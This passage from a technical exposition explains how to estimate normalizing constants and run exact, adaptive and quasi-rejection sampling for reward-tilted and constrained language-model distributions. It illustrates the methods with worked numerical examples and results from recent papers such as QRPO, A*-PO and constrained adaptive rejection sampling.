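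Eikema calls this an estimation circularity. His solution is to know a bound on the weights in advance. By Popoviciu's inequality, a quantity that always lies between 0 and M has a variance of at most M²/4. The average of N such quantities has a variance of at most M²/(4N), regardless of which sample is drawn.

Capping the weights supplies such a bound for any proposal. Replace each w(x) with min(w(x), c), and the average estimates

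Z_c = Σₓ min(P(x), c·q(x))

with a variance of at most c²/(4N). This guarantee applies to Z_c, which is never larger than Z. In the four-kind example a cap of 5 gives Z_c = 1.60, and 100 candidates estimate it with a standard error of at most 0.25. A cap of 50 leaves all weights unchanged, so Z_c equals Z, but the guaranteed standard error is then 2.5, more than Z itself. Bringing the guarantee down to 10 percent of Z would take about 15,000 candidates, compared with the 584 that are actually enough. The cap therefore lets us choose between a firm statement about a smaller quantity and a weak statement about Z.

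With the base model as proposal, a hard filter has weights of 0 and 1, so Popoviciu's inequality bounds the variance of the estimate of Z directly. For a million samples, the variance is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Eikema's thesis prints the variance bound after a ± sign next to the estimates of Z, which makes them look far more precise than the bound implies. The standard deviation is more than three times the estimate for "Wikileaks". The number of texts that pass the filter follows a binomial distribution, so an exact binomial confidence interval is valid, and it is much narrower than Popoviciu's inequality gives.

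Eikema also considers targets with distributional constraints on biographies. The highest possible weight there is 304,868, and he concludes that a reasonable bound on the variance would take at least 10¹² samples. That number seems too pessimistic because it ignores the size of Z. He estimates Z at about 800 for biographies of scientists, half of them women. By the same inequality, a standard error of 10 percent of Z requires about 3.6 million samples.

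### Averages under the target

The same candidates can estimate the average of any feature f(x) under the target, such as the share of responses of kind D:

E_p[f(x)] ≈ Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

This is a self-normalized estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights replaces Z with Ẑ, so the unknown constant cancels. Khalifa and colleagues used such weighted averages to find the parameters λ of their distributional constraints.

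The ratio is biased because its numerator and denominator are both random, although the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The true share of kind D is 24.4 percent, but the estimate averages about 20 percent over all batches of 100 candidates. Batches with zero, one or two responses of kind D give estimates of 0, 24 and 39 percent. A batch without D is especially misleading because f(x) = 0 for every candidate, so the estimated error is also zero.

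Eikema and colleagues use a single set of proposal samples to estimate Z, Z_c for every cap of interest, and averages under each capped distribution. We can also reuse stored rewards for different values of τ, since only the exponent changes, but the estimate gets worse as τ falls. Halving τ in the four-kind example squares the weights, so D's weight becomes 2,500 and Z becomes 28.75. A batch without D would then give about 3.8, which is too low by a factor of nearly eight.

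### Bounds from both sides

The estimate Ẑ computed from proposal samples is more often too low than too high. Since Ẑ is never negative and has mean Z, Markov's inequality limits the probability that it exceeds 20Z to at most 5 percent. No comparable rule limits how far Ẑ can fall below Z, so an upper bound on Z requires other evidence, such as exact samples from the target.

The case of one candidate shows why. The average of log w(x) depends on which distribution supplies the text:

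E_q[log w(x)] = log Z − KL(q‖p)

E_p[log w(x)] = log Z + KL(p‖q)

The average over proposal samples is thus a lower bound on log Z, and the average over target samples is an upper bound. In the four-kind example, the bounds are 0.32 and 1.44, and the true value is 0.72. The gap between the bounds is the sum of the two KL divergences.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends this to many candidates, including methods that reweight and resample unfinished texts during generation. For complete texts the argument is short. Take N − 1 candidates from the proposal, insert one exact sample from the target at a random position, and compute Ẑ from all N. The probability of obtaining a particular batch this way is

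(1/N) Σⱼ p(xⱼ) ∏_{i≠j} q(xᵢ) = ∏ᵢ q(xᵢ) · Ẑ/Z

Modified sampling multiplies a batch's ordinary probability by Ẑ/Z, so batches with a high Ẑ are over-represented. The average of log Ẑ over modified batches is log Z plus the KL divergence from the modified to the ordinary batches, so it is at least log Z. Averaging over ordinary batches instead gives log Z minus the KL divergence in the other direction, which is a lower bound on log Z.

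Both bounds approach log Z as N grows. In the four-kind example with N = 100, they are about 0.69 and 0.75. Since log Z lies between them, neither is off by more than the gap, which here corresponds to about 6 percent of Z. A wide gap means the weights vary too much for the chosen N, usually because the proposal puts too little probability on part of the target.

Proposal samples alone may not reveal that problem. For example, 99 candidates with no D among them have an average weight of 1.57. An exact sample from the target is a D 24 percent of the time, and adding one D to the 99 candidates raises the average to 2.05. A few exact samples can still miss a kind that is rare under the target, but such a kind contributes little to Z. The bounds hold only on average over batches, so the gap computed from a single batch of each type can be misleading.

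Exact samples are hard to obtain because sampling from the target is the original problem. Rejection sampling can supply them if it doesn't take too much compute. Some other cases allow a trick that the 2024 paper credits to work on bidirectional Monte Carlo by Grosse and colleagues. Suppose the target is the distribution of opening paragraphs that lead to a given second paragraph. If the base model generates an opening and then a second paragraph, the opening is an exact sample from the target defined by that second paragraph.

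This trick gives one exact sample, but only for a random continuation. That is enough to test how well a sampler works on typical cases, but it doesn't help with an ordinary reward tilt. We could divide exp(r(x)/τ) by its largest value and treat the result as the probability of observing a "yes" rather than a "no". We would then have to keep drawing samples until we observed a "yes", which is rejection sampling again.

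### Every prompt has its own constant

In the GPT-2 experiments, the model generated text without a prompt, so the whole task had a single Z, and it was reasonable to draw a million samples once to estimate it. A chat model has a different base distribution, and therefore a different Z, for every prompt.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model is right with probability v. Then

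Z = 1 + v(e^(1/τ) − 1)

With τ = 0.1, a question that the model answers correctly half the time has Z ≈ 11,000, and a question with a success rate of 1 percent has Z ≈ 220. Using one question's Z for the other would make every probability wrong by a factor of 50. A pilot batch for one prompt therefore does not reliably estimate Z for another.

If every prompt resembled the four-kind example, estimating each Z with a typical error of 10 percent would take 584 candidates per prompt, or 584,000 for a thousand prompts. With 16 candidates per prompt, the typical error would be 60 percent. Training a network to predict log Z from the prompt would share information across prompts, but it would replace the sampling error with a prediction error of unknown size.

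Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show that with the base model as proposal, Z depends only on the distribution of rewards for the prompt. Grouping texts with equal rewards turns the sum over texts into

Z = E[exp(r/τ)]

where r is the reward of a random response from the base model. This removes the huge space of texts from the problem, but the upper tail of the rewards remains. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then log Z is the mean reward divided by τ, plus σ²/(2τ²). For a mean of 0, σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the value of τ log Z is 5. The estimate from a batch can never exceed the highest reward in that batch, which for eight responses is about 1.4 on average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples. Actual rewards have a maximum, so the normal model exaggerates the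 problem at small τ, but any long upper tail causes the same kind of error.

### Training methods that need the constant

Some fine-tuning methods also have to deal with Z. Rearranging the definition of the tilt gives an equation that holds for every response:

τ log(p(x)/a(x)) = r(x) − τ log Z

One could train a model by replacing p with the model's own distribution and minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Every term is easy to compute except Z. The widely used direct preference optimization (DPO) method compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels when one response's equation is subtracted from the other's. Two methods from 2025 keep the single-response equation and obtain Z instead of canceling it.

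*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates τ log Z separately for each training prompt. Its method, A*-PO, draws eight responses per prompt from the base model before training and applies the average-weight formula. During training, it generates one response per prompt and fits the equation above. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several new responses to each prompt at every step, and PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict rewards.

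On competition mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 11 hours, including the initial sampling, compared with about 20 hours for GRPO and PPO. It solved 76.2 percent of a standard 500-problem test set, compared with 73.2 percent for GRPO and 74.4 percent for PPO. With the smaller models, the three methods scored within about one percentage point of one another.

Eight responses can easily miss a rare kind of response. If the base model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail with 66 percent probability, and the estimate of τ log Z is then exactly 0. With τ = 0.1, the true value is 0.70. Brantley and colleagues use τ = 0.5 for this step, which lowers the true value to 0.14 and makes the error from a miss much smaller. In their error bound, the term that comes from estimating the constant grows with the smaller of e^(1/τ) − 1 and the inverse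 of the lowest success rate.

For training, however, A*-PO sets τ to 0.001, so the estimated constant belongs to a different target from the one in the equation, and no normalized distribution can satisfy the equation exactly. At such a small τ, the gradient depends mainly on the reward minus the estimated constant. The constant then serves as a measure of each problem's difficulty, and a correct answer to a harder problem counts for more. This may explain why a rough estimate is good enough. In a test with 1 to 32 responses per prompt, accuracy leveled off at around eight. Leaving out problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28 percent without lowering accuracy. A*-PO's success is therefore weak evidence that eight samples can determine Z.

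Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z is known. Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the share of base-model responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, quantiles of base-model responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The constant is then

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/τ) dt = τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)

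for every prompt. With τ = 0.1 it is about 2,203.

The drawback is that this changes the target distribution. The new target depends only on how responses rank, so a response that is slightly better than the rest gets the same boost as one that is far better. Matrenok and colleagues note that the resulting distribution resembles best-of-N with N = 1/τ + 1, or 11 candidates at τ = 0.1.

Computing Z exactly also shifts the estimation error to the quantile. With n reference responses, the quantile estimate has a standard error of √(F(1 − F)/n), where F is the true quantile. For n = 10, this is 0.16 in the middle of the range and 0.03 at the 99th percentile. These errors are modest and don't grow as τ falls, although the exponent divides them by τ. In the main chat experiments, one to three reference responses per prompt were enough for competitive results. When the training responses came from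 the base model, adding more references steadily improved results.

The formula fails when many responses have the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and success rate v, wrong answers have quantile 1 − v and correct ones have quantile 1, so

Z = (1 − v)e^((1−v)/τ) + v·e^(1/τ)

At τ = 0.1 this is about 11,100 for v = 0.5 and 20,000 for v = 0.01. Both are far from 2,203, and the value again differs for each prompt. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a version that estimates the frequency of each value from samples. They treat the share of passed tests in programming tasks as continuous, which is doubtful for problems where most programs pass all the tests or none.

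## Exact rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target without an estimate of Z. It needs a cap c instead, a number that no importance weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x) exceeds. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a text x from the proposal q and compute w(x).
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u is less than w(x)/c, output x. Otherwise discard x and start again.

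### Why the output is exact

An attempt outputs a particular text x if the proposal generates x and x then passes the test. The probability of both is

q(x) · w(x)/c = q(x) · P(x)/(c·q(x)) = P(x)/c

The proposal cancels. Summing over all texts gives the probability that an attempt outputs anything at all, which is the acceptance rate Z/c. Given that an attempt succeeds, the probability that it outputs x is

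(P(x)/c) / (Z/c) = P(x)/Z = p(x)

Each attempt uses a fresh candidate and a fresh u, so the outputs are also independent of one another. Although Z appears in the proof, the procedure does not use it. After a run, Z can be estimated as c times the observed acceptance rate, but the average weight of the same candidates is a less noisy estimate.

Rejection sampling draws an average of c/Z candidates per output. The lowest valid cap c is the largest weight, and c/Z then equals the maximum ratio R. A higher cap keeps the output exact, but doubling the cap doubles the average number of candidates.

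In the four-kind example the largest weight is 50 and Z is 2.05, so the acceptance rate is 4.1 percent, or one output per 24.4 candidates. On average, 10,000 candidates give the following:

| Kind | Candidates | Chance of passing | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 2% | 140 | 34.1% |
| B | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 19.5% |
| C | 900 | 10% | 90 | 22.0% |
| D | 100 | 100% | 100 | 24.4% |

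The last column is the target distribution, which the sampler produces by rejecting almost all candidates of the common kinds. The number of candidates needed per output varies considerably, and about one output in twenty takes more than 71.

### Caps for filters and rewards

For a hard filter with the base model as proposal, the cap is 1 and the random number u is unnecessary. The average number of candidates needed per accepted text is the inverse of the pass rate, such as the 435 candidates per text that contains "amazing". *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guarantee on how many candidates the sampler will reject before the first success.

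For a reward tilt, the weight is exp(r(x)/τ). If no reward exceeds r_max, the cap is

c = exp(r_max/τ)

and a candidate passes with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/τ). Halving τ squares the cap. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 485 million at τ = 0.05.

The expected number of candidates per output grows more slowly than the cap, because Z grows too. In the four-kind example, halving τ raises the cap from 50 to 2,500 and Z from 2.05 to 28.75. The acceptance rate falls from 4.1 to 1.15 percent, so each output takes 87 candidates on average instead of 24. The rate never drops below 1 percent, however small τ becomes, because the highest-reward kind makes up 1 percent of the candidates and is always accepted.

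*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives exp(r_max/τ) as the number of candidates needed to sample a reward tilt by rejection sampling. For rewards with a minimum of zero, this is the worst case, because the normalizing constant Z is then at least 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 0.1, and the base model is right 1 percent of the time, each output takes about 100 candidates. The number approaches the worst case of about 22,000 only when correct answers are far rarer than one in 22,000.

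But setting r_max higher than necessary increases the number of draws needed per accepted sample. If a reward model can return 1 in principle but no response to this prompt scores above 0.8, using r_max = 1 instead of 0.8 at τ = 0.1 multiplies the expected number of draws by e², or about 7.4.

### When no valid cap is known

The proof requires that w(x)/c never exceed 1. If a text's weight is above the cap c, the text is under-represented even though the sampler accepts it every time it is proposed. For some pairs of distributions, such as the two Poisson distributions in the first section, this happens with any cap. Their ratio exceeds a cap of 2 at counts of 18 and above, and a cap of 4 at counts of 26 and above.

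Texts of limited length do have a largest weight, but Eikema and colleagues note that the sampler needs a bound on it in advance, which is rarely available when the proposal is a neural network. Drawing a tenth of the candidates from the base model, as described earlier, supplies a bound. However, this cap is ten times the cap for the base model alone, and Z is the same, so the sampler needs ten times as many candidates as it would using the base model alone. A better proposal makes exact rejection sampling more efficient only if someone can prove a tighter cap for it. This is the main reason to consider deliberately setting the cap too low, which the next section covers.

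Suppose a sampler sets the cap c to the largest weight seen so far and updates it before testing each candidate. The first candidate always passes, because c equals its own weight and so w(x)/c = 1. A run that stops after one output therefore returns an ordinary sample from the proposal.

Longer runs also start with biased outputs. In the four-kind example, the cap soon reaches 5 and stays there until the first response of kind D, which comes after 99 other candidates on average. About 31 of those 99 pass with a cap of 5, whereas about 3 would pass with the right cap, so the run starts with about 31 outputs that include no D. Random deletion can repair most of the damage. Whenever the cap rises from c₁ to c₂, the sampler keeps each earlier output with probability c₁/c₂. Going from 5 to 50 deletes about nine tenths of the early outputs and leaves about the right number. But if a heavier kind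 of text has yet to appear, the cap is still too low, and there is no way to tell from the run.

### Fixed budgets and fallback texts

A deployed system can't wait indefinitely. Suppose it makes at most N attempts and then returns some fallback text with distribution f. With acceptance rate A = Z/c, the probability that all N attempts fail is

ε = (1 − A)ᴺ

A success at any attempt follows the target exactly, so the output distribution is the mixture

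s(x) = (1 − ε)·p(x) + ε·f(x)

Its total variation distance from the target is ε times the distance between f and p. If the fallback is a fresh, untested draw from the proposal, the four-kind example gives these values:

| Attempts allowed | Probability of fallback | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 24 | 37% | 0.13 |
| 72 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 110 | 1% | 0.004 |

If the budget equals the mean waiting time, the sampler rejects every draw more than a third of the time. Keeping the probability of fallback below δ takes about (c/Z)·log(1/δ) attempts, which is R·log(1/δ) with the tightest cap. Huang and colleagues use this rule for a sampler that falls back on one extra draw from the base model. The weights in their target grow only linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially, which keeps R manageable. A later section explains the use of this target against reward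 errors.

The choice of fallback affects how closely the output matches the target distribution. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues return the highest-reward candidate if the sampler accepts none. In the four-kind example, D is always accepted, so a failed run contains no D and this fallback usually returns a C. With 24 attempts, the distance from the target rises from 0.13 to 0.24. This fallback is reasonable for a system meant to produce high-reward responses, as theirs is, but a poor choice for one meant to produce responses in the right proportions.

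Returning nothing when no proposal is accepted keeps sampling exact for a single prompt, since every returned text follows the target distribution. Over a set of prompts, however, failures occur mostly on prompts with low acceptance rates, so the outputs over-represent prompts with high acceptance rates.

In *Energy-Inspired Models*, Lawson, Tucker and colleagues (2019) work with images and use a sampler that returns the last draw untested if all earlier ones fail. They avoid a mismatch with the ideal distribution by taking the resulting mixture of accepted and untested draws as their model and training it to fit the data. This doesn't help when the reward or constraint fixes the target in advance.

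### Statistical rejection sampling for preference data

In work on human preferences, "rejection sampling" usually means generating several completions per prompt, keeping those with the highest reward-model scores, and fine-tuning on them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. This procedure has no cap or random test, and it doesn't sample from the reward tilt.

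Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) brought rejection sampling to this setting in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They argue that the response pairs used for direct preference optimization (DPO) should come from the reward-tilted distribution, which they approximate with this method.

A fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters generates 64 responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model rates each response by the log-odds that it beats a fixed baseline response. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the algorithm uses the highest reward in the pool, r_max, as the cap. It goes through the pool repeatedly and accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is 0.5. It removes each response it accepts from the pool and stops when it has accepted eight. If the best response beats the baseline 90 percent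 of the time, a response that equals the baseline is accepted with probability (1/9)², or 1 in 81.

Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but it is not exact with 64. The highest reward in the pool is a valid cap for the responses in it, but responses outside it cannot be selected. In the four-kind example, 53 percent of such pools would contain no D. The procedure is closer to importance resampling, which draws from a fixed pool in proportion to weight. Removing accepted responses adds another distortion, because a response that should have half of the probability fills only one of the eight places. The candidates also came from a truncated, low-temperature version of the model, so the algorithm approximates a tilt of that version.

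The experiment measured the quality of the trained models, not the distance from the target. Its main comparison trained the same model with the same loss on pairs from three sources. A larger language model judged how often each result beat a reference text, and human raters picked the best of the three outputs, with some ties:

| Source of training pairs | Summaries: model judge | Summaries: humans | Dialogue: model judge | Dialogue: humans |
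|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Ordinary samples, labeled by the reward model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Rejection sampling, labeled by the reward model | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

According to the model judge, most of the gain in dialogue came from labeling fresh samples with the reward model, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points, though human raters saw a larger benefit. In summarization, a tournament among all 64 ordinary samples reached 71.1 percent with the model judge, less than a point below rejection sampling. The results support using rewards to choose training pairs, but they are weak evidence that the pairs must be drawn from the tilted distribution.

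### Rejecting single tokens

Rejection also works on one token at a time. Masking checks every token in the vocabulary at every step, which often means more than 100,000 checks per step. Software can precompute these checks when the constraint is a grammar, but not when it is an arbitrary program that inspects the text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) instead draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If the token breaks the constraint, the method sets its probability to zero and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the distribution that masking would give, and most steps need two or three checks.

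The complete text then has the same bias as masked text. Correcting it requires the weight from the earlier section on proposals, the product over all steps of z, the probability that the model gives to allowed tokens. Masking computes z along the way, but a sampler that checks three tokens doesn't know it. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling estimates z by continuing the search. Let n₀ be the number of rejected tokens before the first valid one and m their total probability. The sampler keeps drawing, without the rejected tokens, until it finds a valid token again, which takes n₁ further rejections. The estimate is

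ẑ = (1 − m)/(n₀ + n₁ + 1)

A vocabulary of two tokens shows that its average is correct. Suppose the valid token has probability 0.2 and the invalid one 0.8.

| Course of the search | Probability | Estimate ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, then valid | 0.04 | 1 |
| Valid, then invalid and valid | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| Invalid and valid, then valid | 0.80 | 0.2/2 = 0.1 |

The mean is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, the correct value. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the mean is correct for any vocabulary. Single estimates are rough, but their product over all steps has the correct mean, which is enough for importance weighting.

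The estimates are used in sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts in parallel, drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. The token sampler is exact at each step, but the finished texts follow the target distribution only approximately. The error shrinks as the number of parallel texts grows.

On strings that had to match complicated patterns, token rejection took 0.13 seconds per string and masking took 6.91 seconds, with similar accuracy. This speedup of about 50 times applies to constraints without a precomputed mask. The next table gives accuracy on the other four tasks, with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The weighted method used five parallel texts, and filtering used ten complete samples.

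| Task | Base model | Token rejection only | Filtering complete texts | Weighted token rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules (quality score) | 15.0% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 56.8% |

The weights help most when the token check can't detect dead ends in advance, as with planning goals. They add nothing for molecules, where the check allows a token only if a valid molecule can still follow. For database queries, the weighted method's advantage over plain filtering is well within the error bars, and it took nearly twice as long. None of these scores measures how close the output is to the target distribution.

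### Remembering invalid beginnings

A newer method, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), combines token-level checks with exact sampling of whole texts. The base model writes a complete text, and the method rejects it if it is invalid. At each position in the text, a grammar checker lists all the tokens that could not have come next. The method stores these tokens and their probabilities in a tree, so that later attempts avoid the invalid beginnings they form.

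Let g(u) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix u, avoids every recorded beginning. The sampler then chooses the next token y with probability

a(y | u) · g(uy)/g(u)

This rule has the same form as the exact next-token rule, but it replaces ψ, the probability of an acceptable ending, with g, an upper bound on ψ that gets tighter with each attempt. The sampler generates a complete valid text x with probability a(x)/g(∅), where g(∅) is the bound for the empty prefix. Since g(∅) is the same for all valid texts, accepting all of them gives exact samples, and the acceptance rate is Z/g(∅). A loose g therefore requires more candidates but doesn't bias the output.

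In the five-bit example, the valid strings are 00000 and every string that starts with 1, and the first attempt succeeds with probability 17/32, or 53 percent. If that attempt begins with 01, the sampler rules out that prefix, which has probability 1/4, and the success rate rises to 71 percent. Once the sampler has generated 00000, it has ruled out 01, 001, 0001 and 00001, so every later attempt succeeds.

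Parys and colleagues compare this with plain rejection and with an older adaptive version that records only the rejected text or its shortest invalid beginning. The table gives the number of generations each method needed:

| Task | Plain rejection | Older adaptive version | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 distinct valid molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
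| One query for each of 1,034 database questions | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,146 |

The XML files were starting inputs for a program that searches for software bugs. It executed about 7,985 lines of code with files from the exact sampler and 7,115 with masked files. An approximate Markov chain sampler reached 7,965, so exact sampling improved little on approximate sampling in this test. On database queries, weighted token rejection with ten parallel texts was about as accurate as the new method, given the spread between runs, but it generated ten texts per question instead of 1.1.

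The reduction in candidates depends on invalid texts sharing beginnings. A 30-token text can still come to contain "amazing" until very near its end, so the method can record almost no invalid beginnings early on and still needs close to 435 candidates. On one task, writing test files for a database with the grammar included in the prompt, the new method failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts with any of the smaller models tested. The method also helps little with a reward tilt, which gives every text some probability and so never rules out a beginning.

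## Quasi-rejection sampling

Exact rejection sampling needs a cap that no importance weight exceeds, and for a prompted or fine-tuned proposal nobody usually knows one. Quasi-rejection sampling works with any positive cap, but its samples only approximate the target. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022), in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, present it as a way to trade accuracy for speed by a known amount. The procedure has two steps:

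1. Draw a text x from the proposal q and compute w(x) = P(x)/q(x).
2. Output x with probability min(1, w(x)/c). Otherwise discard it and start again.

Quasi-rejection sampling differs from exact rejection sampling only in the minimum, which limits the acceptance probability to 1. A text whose weight is twice the cap would need an acceptance probability of 2, so even by accepting it every time, the sampler accepts it only half as often as it should.

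### The output distribution

An attempt outputs a particular text x with probability

q(x) · min(1, w(x)/c) = min(P(x), c·q(x))/c

Let P_c(x) = min(P(x), c·q(x)) be the capped score and Z_c its sum over all texts, the same Z_c that appeared earlier as an estimate with guaranteed error bars. Adding up the probabilities of all texts gives the acceptance rate

A = Z_c/c

and dividing by it gives the output distribution

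p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c

Quasi-rejection sampling is therefore exact rejection sampling for a slightly different target, in which the scores are capped. Its outputs are independent, and the probability that it outputs a given text can be computed from an estimate of Z_c. A later section uses this probability to estimate the sampler's distance from the original target. Markov chain samplers, which the next section covers, offer no practical way to compute it.

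If the cap is at or below the smallest weight, every candidate passes and the output follows the proposal distribution, whereas a cap at or above the largest weight makes it follow the target. A hard filter gives invalid texts a weight of 0, so they never pass, however low the cap. Kim and colleagues note that as the cap approaches zero, the method becomes plain filtering of the proposal, which is what their method GUARD does.

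In the four-kind example with a cap of 5, the sampler accepts 20 percent of the candidates of kind A, 40 percent of kind B, and all of kinds C and D. Out of 10,000 candidates, it outputs 1,400 of kind A, 800 of B, 900 of C and 100 of D. It accepts 32 percent overall, so an output takes about three candidates instead of the 24 that exact sampling needs. But kind D makes up only 3 percent of the outputs, when it should be 24 percent. The table shows the results for other caps. Its fifth column gives an upper limit on the TVD, derived below.

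| Cap c | Acceptance rate | Share of kind D | TVD from target | Bound on TVD | KL(p‖output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.5% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 32% | 3.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 6.1% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 7.2% | 13.9% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 4.1% | 24.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a reward tilt with the base model as proposal, capping the weights at c = exp(r_c/τ) is the same as clipping the reward at r_c. In the example, a cap of 5 lowers D's reward from 3.91 to 1.61, the reward of kind C. The objective J, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is 0.54 for the resulting output, compared with 0.32 for the base model and 0.72 for the target. With three candidates per output, the sampler thus achieves more than half of the possible improvement in J, even though D is still rare.

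Eikema traces the capped distribution to rejection control, an earlier method that Liu, Chen and Wong described in 1998 as a way to avoid computationally demanding calculations on samples with small weights.

### Why a higher cap never increases the distance

Eikema and colleagues prove that raising the cap never increases the distance from the target, under any f-divergence. The first version of their work, from 2021, did not include this theorem.

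One way to see why it holds is to ask what any accept-or-reject rule can achieve. Suppose a rule accepts each text x with some probability α(x), and its overall acceptance rate is A. It then outputs x with probability

s(x) = q(x)·α(x)/A ≤ q(x)/A

because α(x) cannot exceed 1. At an acceptance rate of 10 percent, no text can become more than ten times as frequent as it is in the proposal. Since c/Z_c equals 1/A, we can write the output of quasi-rejection sampling in terms of the same ceiling:

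p_c(x) = min(P(x)/Z_c, q(x)/A)

Texts with weights above the cap get the maximum allowed probability. The other texts share the remaining probability in the same proportions as in the target.

No other rule with the same acceptance rate gets closer to the target. To prove this, we can use the fact that every f-divergence is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum or integral of terms of the form

H_t = Σ max(0, p(x) − t·s(x))

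for different values of t ≥ 0. (TVD is the single term H₁.) Because of the ceiling, H_t is at least Σ max(0, p(x) − t·q(x)/A). It is also at least 1 − t, the sum of the differences without the maximum. For p_c, H_t equals the larger of these two limits at every t. If t is at most Z_c/Z, no difference is negative and the sum is 1 − t. If t is larger, only texts above the cap contribute, and for them s(x) is exactly q(x)/A.

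The theorem follows because raising the cap lowers the acceptance rate or leaves it unchanged, so the ceiling rises or stays the same. Every distribution that a rule could produce under the old ceiling is still possible under the new one, so the best choice cannot be further from the target. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* reports a rejection scheme with the same kind of optimality, for any f-divergence and a given sampling budget, in work on models that use a discriminator to judge their samples. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, find that von Neumann's original method is essentially optimal for approximate sampling.

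The theorem applies to the overall distance, not to each feature. In the example, the target share of kind C is 22 percent. Its share of the output rises from 9 percent at a cap of 1 to 28 percent at a cap of 5, then falls back to 22 percent at a cap of 50. Someone who tuned the cap by watching only C would stop between 2 and 5, where D is still almost absent. Eikema saw a similar pattern in real text, where the divergence from the base model did not change in a single direction as the cap rose.

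### A bound on the total variation distance

The other theorem limits the TVD by the probability that the target gives to texts above the cap:

TVD(p, p_c) ≤ p({x : w(x) > c})

TVD equals the sum of p(x) − p_c(x) over the texts that the sampler under-represents. A text with a weight at or below the cap keeps its full score, and Z_c is never larger than Z, so p_c(x) = P(x)/Z_c is at least p(x). The sampler can therefore under-represent only texts with weights above the cap. Each of these contributes at most p(x) to the sum, so TVD is at most their total probability under p.

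In the example, only kind D has a weight above a cap of 5, so the bound is 0.24, while the actual TVD is 0.21. The bound ignores how far a weight exceeds the cap, so it stays at 0.24 until the cap reaches 50, although the TVD has halved by a cap of 25. The gap is proportionally wider for the two Poisson distributions with means 11 and 10. With a cap of 2, the counts whose weights exceed the cap have a total probability of 0.032 under the target, but the TVD is only about 0.0035.

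The bound also implies that the method can get arbitrarily close to the target, even if the weights have no upper limit, provided the proposal can produce every text the target can. For any ε > 0, some finite set of texts holds all but ε of the target's probability, and a cap as high as the largest weight in that set keeps the TVD at or below ε. Exact rejection sampling is impossible for the Poisson pair, but Eikema and colleagues found that quasi-rejection sampling could accept a quarter of the candidates with a TVD below 0.0001.

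### Choosing the cap

The cap has no natural scale. To cover acceptance rates from 100 percent down to one in 100,000, Eikema used caps of up to 6 for texts containing "Wikileaks" and up to 9.3 million for biographies of scientists. The acceptance rate is easier to interpret, so it is more practical to decide how many candidates to draw per output and then find the cap that gives the corresponding rate.

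A pilot batch of N candidates supplies the necessary information. For a given cap c, let S be the sum of the pilot weights at or below c and b the number of pilot weights above it. The estimated acceptance rate is

A ≈ (S/c + b)/N

because each candidate above the cap passes for certain and each of the others passes with probability w/c. Eikema's algorithm sorts the weights, keeps a running total, and computes this rate with the cap set to each pilot weight in turn. The wanted rate falls between two neighboring entries in the resulting list. S and b do not change between them, so we can solve for the cap:

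c = S/(N·A − b)

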